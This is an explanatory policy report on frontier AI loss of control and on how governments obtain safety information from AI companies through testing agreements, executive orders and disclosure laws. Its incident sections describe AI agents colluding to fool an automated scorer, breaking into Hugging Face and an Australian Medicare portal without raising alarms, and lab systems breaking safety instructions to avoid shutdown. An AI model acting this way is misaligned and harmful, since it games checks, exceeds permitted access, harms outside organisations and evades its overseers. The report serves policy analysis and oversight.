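# Government talks with AI experts, and international agreement on keeping advanced AI under control

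## What is frontier AI, and what would make a system uncontrollable?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Unlike AI that does one job, such as reading mammograms, the same frontier model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal using tools such as a web browser, often for long stretches without a person checking. Governments now have to decide what limits, if any, to put on building such systems. Some of those decisions would need agreement between countries, because a system that escaped its developer's control might not stay in one country.

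### Who builds it, and what it can do

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, according to the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of the total. The United States has a larger lead in computing power, with about 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, compared with 15% in China. That count leaves out secret facilities, but it would take a great many of them to change the ranking. Further up the supply chain, one Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

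These systems have improved quickly. The Panel reports that the best models' score on a test of PhD-level science questions rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Researchers can't use scores this close to the maximum to distinguish between very strong models, so they also measure how long a task an AI agent can complete alone. One study cited by the Panel found that this length doubled every four to seven months for certain software tasks. As of late 2026, the leading models often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

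### What counts as losing control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. An agent that deletes the wrong file has acted against its operator's wishes, but this is not loss of control, because the operator can halt it and restore the file. A system is uncontrollable if its developer cannot reliably correct it or shut it down, even if it has not yet done any harm.

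Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only partly fit that second definition. Their developer cannot recall the copies, but the serious worry is about systems that nobody can switch off, and whoever runs a copy can still switch it off.

Misuse differs from loss of control because the model is doing what its user wants, as when a criminal has it write ransomware. Ordinary malfunction is closer to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of AI risks, lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But an ordinary fault can be repaired in the usual way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that actively resists correction is much harder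 to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

The boundaries are somewhat blurred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous system or passively cede control. In a passive case, the AI need not be hostile. Institutions hand it one decision after another because it is faster or cheaper, until no human can follow the decisions well enough to take them back.

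People who argue about whether loss of control has "already happened" are often using different definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected a range of them. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which includes much everyday misbehaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts that wording and bases its planning on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", because responders can still act if regaining control is possible.

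### Control as a matter of degree

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control on a scale, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction. They do not claim that the boundaries are exact.

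In the mildest case, a system does something wrong and its operators notice and turn it off only days later. In more serious cases, the operators can turn it off but cannot undo what it did, or can stop it only by shutting down something they depend on. In the most serious cases, the system itself resists correction, for instance by hiding what it is doing, copying itself elsewhere or disabling the tools people use to stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a similar scale, with ineffective correction at level five, and predicts that loss of control will come gradually.

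How controllable a system is depends partly on its surroundings. The same model is easier to control with no internet access and few permissions than with access to a power company's network. Stix and colleagues base their advice to governments on limiting such access, because researchers understand too little about the models' own tendencies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

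### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. A model that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results speeds up the research behind the next model. That model is better at the same work, so the one after it arrives sooner. This acceleration still happens if people remain involved throughout.

Using AI to develop new AI threatens human control mainly by leaving less time to find and fix one model's faults before the next arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that testers need three months to find a model's faults and its developer needs three more to fix them. If new models arrive a year apart, there are six months to spare. If they arrive four months apart, the next model is already running before the fix is ready, and it may have the same fault if the faulty model helped build it. People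 also do less of the research themselves, so fewer of them know why the new system behaves as it does. For these reasons, some proposed international agreements would restrict using AI this way.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict well how much this would speed up progress. By September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. His account deserves weight because he can see internal evidence,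 but it doesn't settle the matter, since outsiders cannot check that evidence and he has a company to run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents got around their developer's restrictions and attacked another company. The developer, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was running a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents each tried to break into a practice target. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets were unintentionally impossible to break into by permitted means. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts.

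OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in internal software they all used. Within days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, took assignments from one another and settled on a shared goal of fooling the automated scorer that would mark their results. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. The check they were trying to bypass did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, and they already had answers that would have passed.

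In their written reasoning, the agents often described the attack as outside their task, and sometimes as unethical, but this seldom stopped them. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face's later timeline names only one kind of customer content that the agents reached: solutions to cybersecurity tests, in five datasets. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. The slow response is more troubling. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages.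 Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, and in the meantime agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

This was a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, but it shows that current agents can adopt a goal nobody gave them, work together and knowingly overstep a limit without their developer noticing for days. Nobody designed the test to provoke this, so it is stronger evidence than most laboratory demonstrations.

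The attack does not show agents fighting to stay in control. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents noted this and waited. The attack is also limited evidence about products in ordinary use, because OpenAI had left off safeguards that protect its public models. OpenAI, which has the most to gain from the result, later repeated the test with its standard ChatGPT setup and reported that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

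METR's account also has weak points, which METR lists. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public details. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. There was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

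### How likely is a severe case?

Informed people disagree widely about this. Three judgements from late 2025 and 2026, none of them a probability, give an idea of the range.

Stix and colleagues argued in November 2025 that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They reasoned that competition will keep pushing AI into higher-stakes roles with wider permissions, and that even well-designed systems sometimes fail. They set no date and declined to quantify the likelihood.

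Amodei's warning of September 2026 is much more specific. He accepts that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, but fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and its weakest assumption is that behaviour will not improve as capability does, since OpenAI and others are now training specifically against what went wrong in July. One of the investigators is less reassured, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack might be the last warning shot anyone gets.

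Uuk and colleagues gave the most cautious reading in October 2026. They graded 19 studies of eight traits that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to self-replicate, and rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is low. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and none scored highly on how well its findings would apply to real use. Half of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a well-known call to pause AI development in 2023, so the group is not habitually sceptical of AI risk.

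These positions conflict less than they seem to. Uuk and colleagues looked at systems available up to mid-2025. The Hugging Face attack a year later supplies some of the real-world evidence they found missing, but none for the worst cases. As they observe, responsible researchers may be unable to run realistic experiments on those cases. The risk of severe loss of control is real, but as of late 2026 nobody has measured it, so anyone making decisions about it will have to do so before there is proof.

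### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Private companies hold much of the existing evidence, so officials who talk only to other officials will miss it. Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks bring officials together with private experts, such as academics or company researchers. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, who can explore an idea without committing any government to it.

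## Why do governments need structured talks with researchers and companies?

AI companies and governments already talk often, mostly through lobbying and occasional briefings. The case for more structured talks is based on three problems: companies find out about dangers first, the officials who understand AI models seldom have power over them, and by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

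### What companies know first

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public data. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models.

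The damage was slight. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). But this was the first known case of an AI agent breaking into Australian government systems, and the government did not hear of it for almost three months.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Australia, in an email sent at 2.42 am on 10 September to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute,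 the part of government that specialises in AI models, learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

A named contact and a reporting deadline could have cut most of the five-week delay after OpenAI logged the breach. They would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the intrusion and Australia's security agencies had also missed it.

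Governments also depend on companies for news of other incidents and of models that nobody outside the company can use. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July was an internal one, which the company chose to describe publicly in its August *Risk Report* (2026) under the name "Model 2".

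Companies do not always know what their own systems have done. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. It did not find a fourth incident, which dated from January, until August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outsider's questions uncovered the fourth incident, which a duty to report known incidents would not have done.

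### The expertise-authority gap

Even if OpenAI had telephoned the right official in June, that official would have needed the expertise to understand the message and the authority to act on it. In the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, the organisations that can test AI models are usually not the ones with authority over them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 analysis of why talks between the two governments might stall, calls this the expertise-authority gap.

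Asia Society divides the work of governing frontier AI into five functions: technical evaluation (finding out what a model can do), security review (judging whether that endangers the country), industrial policy (weighing the effects on domestic industry), diplomacy, and political authorisation (making a decision that the rest of the government will follow). Neither country has an institution that combines all five.

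The US AI safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but companies submit to its tests voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. American security agencies have much more authority, but they specialize in networks and adversaries and know less about how models behave. China's foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks, but it lacks the staff to assess models and the rank to direct the ministries that regulate AI. Some Chinese institutes can assess models, but they do not set policy.

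Experts' ties to industry can also make them politically difficult to hire. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had previously worked at Anthropic. Small teams inside the leading companies know the most about frontier models, so governments will struggle to find equally good people elsewhere, but hiring from those teams can raise the suspicion that the industry is regulating itself.

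The gap has at least one exception. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. This works partly because the government knows more about nuclear weapons than any AI company does, but no government has comparable knowledge about loss of control of AI.

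Australian ministers plan a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

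Asia Society may put too much weight on bureaucracy. It says an earlier US–China channel, which opened in Geneva in 2024, collapsed mainly because generalist diplomats and security staff ran it. But a new US administration took office soon afterwards, and it might have dropped the talks whoever ran them. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental. It also makes the narrower and more convincing point that when two leaders endorse a dialogue but neither has an institution able to carry it on, they get "a channel, not a process".

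Structured talks can bring together AI model testers, developers and decision-makers regularly enough that a minister has some idea what a test result means before having to act on one. However, they cannot give a testing body legal powers.

### Deciding before the evidence is clear

In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI argued that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it (summarised in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Other fields have this problem too, but it is worse in AI because the technology changes so fast and a severe loss of control might be irreversible.

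Australia has responded to the Medicare breach fairly quickly by the standards of legislation. The government intends to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Even if it does so in January, seven months will have passed since the breach in June. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, the agents that the law first applies to could handle certain software tasks at least twice as long as those agents could handle in June.

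Talks can help if the parties agree in advance what finding would trigger what response. For example, they might agree that a developer will stop using a model for research and call in outside testers once the model can do a specified share of the research itself. Such a commitment requires little of the developer if the model never reaches that threshold. It also lets the parties argue about what counts as enough evidence while no company has a product waiting for release.

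Acting early is also risky because a rule based on a mistaken forecast can be costly and hard to repeal. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks this is where policy is heading. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Conditional commitments partly address this worry, but they work only if someone can tell whether a company has reached the trigger.

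### How much can an outsider confirm?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* are a good test of this, because Anthropic discloses more than it has to and METR's staff know the subject well. In one section, Anthropic argued that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The argument rests on the claims that the models probably cannot do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if such misalignment occurred.

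Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or to Anthropic's training. That reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an official with only the public report would have come away with too favourable a picture.

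Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. By November it had given METR much more access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but added that the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published this finding on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it described, so a government relying on the threshold would have had a late warning at best.

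More access also brought more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing such details might speed up a worrying race between developers. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

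Part of the trouble is that scientists have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) complains that people are discussing how to "verify" and "audit" safety before there is anything firm to audit. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. A skilled outsider can check whether a company's reasoning is coherent and catch omissions, but nobody, inside or outside the company, can yet confirm that the risk is low in the way an auditor confirms a bank balance.

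### What structure adds to lobbying

In ordinary lobbying, a company chooses what to discuss, when, and with which official. It can leave out whatever is inconvenient, and the official does not have to reply or keep much of a record. Structured talks replace some of those choices with rules.

The simplest rule is to keep a standing channel, with named people on both sides who know each other before anything goes wrong, whereas Australia had an inbox. The parties also need shared definitions, or they may believe they have agreed when they have not. Asia Society gives the example of one government that sees AI safety mainly as cyber defence while the other wants access to models to evaluate them. Each may interpret the other's proposals as an evasion or a trick.

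Confidentiality rules could ease the problem that METR ran into. A company can show a trade secret to an official who is legally bound to keep it, even if it would never publish it where competitors could see it. Companies can also use these rules to hide embarrassing facts that have no commercial value, so the rules need a limit. METR's practice is a reasonable model. It keeps the right to disclose that a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

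Participants should also declare their interests, including jobs, shareholdings and close personal ties, so that officials can judge how far to discount what they hear. The talks also need to include people who disagree with their own side. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. A minister who meets only chief executives may hear a softened version of that view, or not hear it at all.

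A duty to respond may matter most, because without one a government can listen and do nothing. Companies should have the same duty. METR's reviews already work a little like this. In May, when Anthropic was preparing to revise an earlier risk report, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and promised to update it again if Anthropic's revised report changed METR's opinions. Anyone can see what METR first said and what changed afterwards, whereas lobbying seldom leaves such a record.

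### Regulatory capture

A serious objection to such talks is that regular, confidential meetings with officials could help companies write their own rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns the rules that should restrain it to its own advantage.

Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture" on 30 November 2026, after Amodei had asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and government power to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen report that his reasoning is about fixed costs. A risk assessment costs roughly the same whoever commissions it, so a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on one family of models will hardly notice the expense, but a firm that makes many small custom models for business customers might have to pay it repeatedly.

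Sacks also objected to a proposed rule's cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs, a measure of how many calculations go into a model. Leading frontier models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If those numbers are right, the rule would catch plenty of developers that are nowhere near the frontier, and he has a point, but only about where the cutoff is set. Moving it close to 10²⁷ would spare most small firms while still covering Anthropic. It would also give less protection against smaller models, which worry many safety advocates because users can download them and strip out their guardrails.

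Other parts of Amodei's plan fit the charge less well. One is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next, which would burden the leading companies most. This does not prove good faith, since a leading company might welcome a rule that preserves the current ranking, but it is an odd proposal from a firm that only wants to burden small rivals. Sacks's position also has a problem. In September he said that making AI safe was up to the developers. If so, the government would know only what developers chose to tell it, and would depend on them more than it does now.

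Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and other critics of the companies fear this more. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. Writing from the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejected President Trump's view that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

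Companies certainly have access to governments, but it is harder to establish how much influence they have. At the G7 summit in June 2026, France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first public call for oversight in September, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. That is compatible with companies getting credit for asking for oversight while nothing binds them, but it is poor evidence that they are dictating strict rules to a compliant government.

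### Can talks be protected from capture?

One remedy is to widen the membership so that start-ups, academics and public-interest groups can contradict the large companies. Who takes part does seem to affect the agenda. The organisers of the UN's July dialogue on AI collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, in which governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. But a university researcher cannot contradict a company about an internal test that only the company has seen. Wider membership therefore works better for questions about priorities and costs, including the ones Sacks raises, than for questions about a model's recent behaviour.

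Governments need independent evaluators for those questions, but people disagree about whether the existing ones qualify. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR does not, because it has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.

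METR has behaved better than this would predict. It said publicly that Anthropic's report fell well short, and that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. It has also run a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so it does not depend on one company's goodwill. The criticism about authority still stands, because an evaluator has a reason to be careful about criticizing a company that can end its access, however honest its staff are. A legal right of access would remove that reason, and public money would help with the staffing. Neither would do much about the social ties, because so few people can do this work.

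The UN panel has tried a third approach, keeping evidence separate from recommendations. Its co-chairs made no policy proposals, on the grounds that doing so would politicise the evidence. This makes it harder for a company to pass off a policy it likes as a scientific finding, but companies can still influence which facts reach the panel because they control many of them. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the panel's own warning about timing. If governments must act before the evidence is clear, somebody has to judge how much risk to accept in the meantime, and a strict separation leaves that judgment to the officials who know least about the models. Experts could go further by setting out what each option would probably do, including waiting, and leaving ministers to choose.

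## What can governments now learn from AI companies, and by what right?

Most of what governments know about unreleased AI models comes from companies that chose to tell them. The European Union, China and California have laws that compel some disclosure, while the US federal government and Britain rely mainly on agreements that companies can leave. But a testing body with no legal powers may learn much more about the risk of losing control of AI than a regulator with strong ones.

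| Arrangement | What the government gets | Must companies take part? | Who sees the result | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements (US) | Models to test before and after release | No | The government and the developer; the public, for some reports | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Up to 30 days with models that are very good at hacking | No | Security agencies, and developers where the agencies see fit | Not under the order, but export controls have had that effect |
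| White House Accord (US) | Nothing directly | No | The company's board | No |
| SB 53 (California) | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal models | Yes | State officials; the public sees safety plans | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Models to test | No | The institute and the developer; often the public | No |
| AI Act (EU) | Documents, incident reports and a right to test models | Yes | The European Commission | Not in advance, but it can restrict or withdraw a model |
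| Registration (China) | Test results, data sources and a service to try out | Yes, for public services | The Cyberspace Administration | Yes |

### Testing by agreement in the United States

CAISI, the US testing institute, gets access to AI models through agreements with individual companies. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements letting it test their major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

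After the White House forced Collin Burns out of CAISI in April, the Commerce Department gave his job to Chris Fall, who once ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. Asia Society writes that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model evaluations while agencies put a new executive order into effect. Such a pause means researchers, other governments and the public learn less, though it need not reduce what the US government learns.

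The Energy Department goes deeper in one narrow area, nuclear risk. Its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting and worked with the company on classifiers, filters that detect when a user may be seeking help with a nuclear weapon. Other developers are getting the method through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The exchange gives Anthropic something it could not easily produce alone, which is probably a stronger reason to keep cooperating than goodwill.

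### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

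A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive it early. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days is a short time to examine an unfamiliar model, although testers who know its predecessor have a head start.

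The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify just because it hid its mistakes from its developer. The order might still cover some models that could escape control, because an agent can get past its restrictions by hacking, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. But the order gives the NSA no particular reason to check whether a model obeys its operators.

The secrecy is harder to assess. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts the classified American test with the EU's public criteria. A sensible reason for hiding the test is that a published threshold could reveal what American agencies can do in cyberspace. That reason applies less well to the rules on how companies take part, which the White House finalised in August but had not released a month later, according to CBS News' *White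 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The rules were still unpublished in mid-October.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules but most open-source developers have not. This worry about regulatory capture is more concrete than most because it doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Companies that have read the rules can plan a launch around the government's expectations, an option their smaller competitors lack. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks which models the rules cover and whether they stop companies from sharing a model with foreign governments.

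### When a request becomes an approval

The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not have created a licensing scheme without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used an existing legal power to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, the public version, because the government feared that foreign adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from public access, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

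Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it widely, and said the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these events as de facto licensing. Conner wrote that article too, and the Center often criticizes the administration, but people with other politics have reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the result a "de facto involuntary" regime, which its author says he predicted when Trump signed the order.

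"Licensing" may suggest a more orderly process than this was. A licensing system has criteria, deadlines and usually an appeal, whereas officials made separate decisions about particular companies. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which fits the evidence better. It is also unclear how closely officials controlled the GPT-5.6 preview. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted the partners, while OpenAI's announcement mentioned only that it had shared their participation with the government.

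Even so, the US government has shown that it can keep a frontier model off the market, which could make companies less candid. A developer that reports a worrying test result might now be unable to release the model, and no published standard defines which results are serious enough to block a release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also warns that officials could demand unrelated concessions in return for approval, including limits on the content a model may produce.

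The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. That would be better for both sides than the present arrangement, because the government would have a clearer right to act and companies would know what they risked by speaking up. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order has already begun building something a mandatory system would need, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

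### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the short text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and to make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

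The findings go to the board, and nothing in the arrangement requires it to share them with the government. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

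Internal checks are useful only if executives act on them. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have heard those warnings and insisted on a response, or it might have heard a summary prepared by the same executives.

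The outside auditor is therefore the most valuable part of the accord, but the text does not define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls being audited. The company and the auditor could also agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks, and customers might still take a favourable report as endorsing the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from the accreditation rules she recommends, but the gap she identifies is real.

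Accrediting AI auditors would achieve less than accrediting financial auditors, because accountants have had decades to agree on what to check. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Rules on conflicts of interest could make auditors honest, but auditors would still need a good test for misalignment.

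### California's reporting law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law that requires frontier developers to tell a government about safety. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state cannot use the law to stop a release.

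The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Few other rules cover internal use, though the agents in both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents were running inside OpenAI. State officials keep the summaries confidential.

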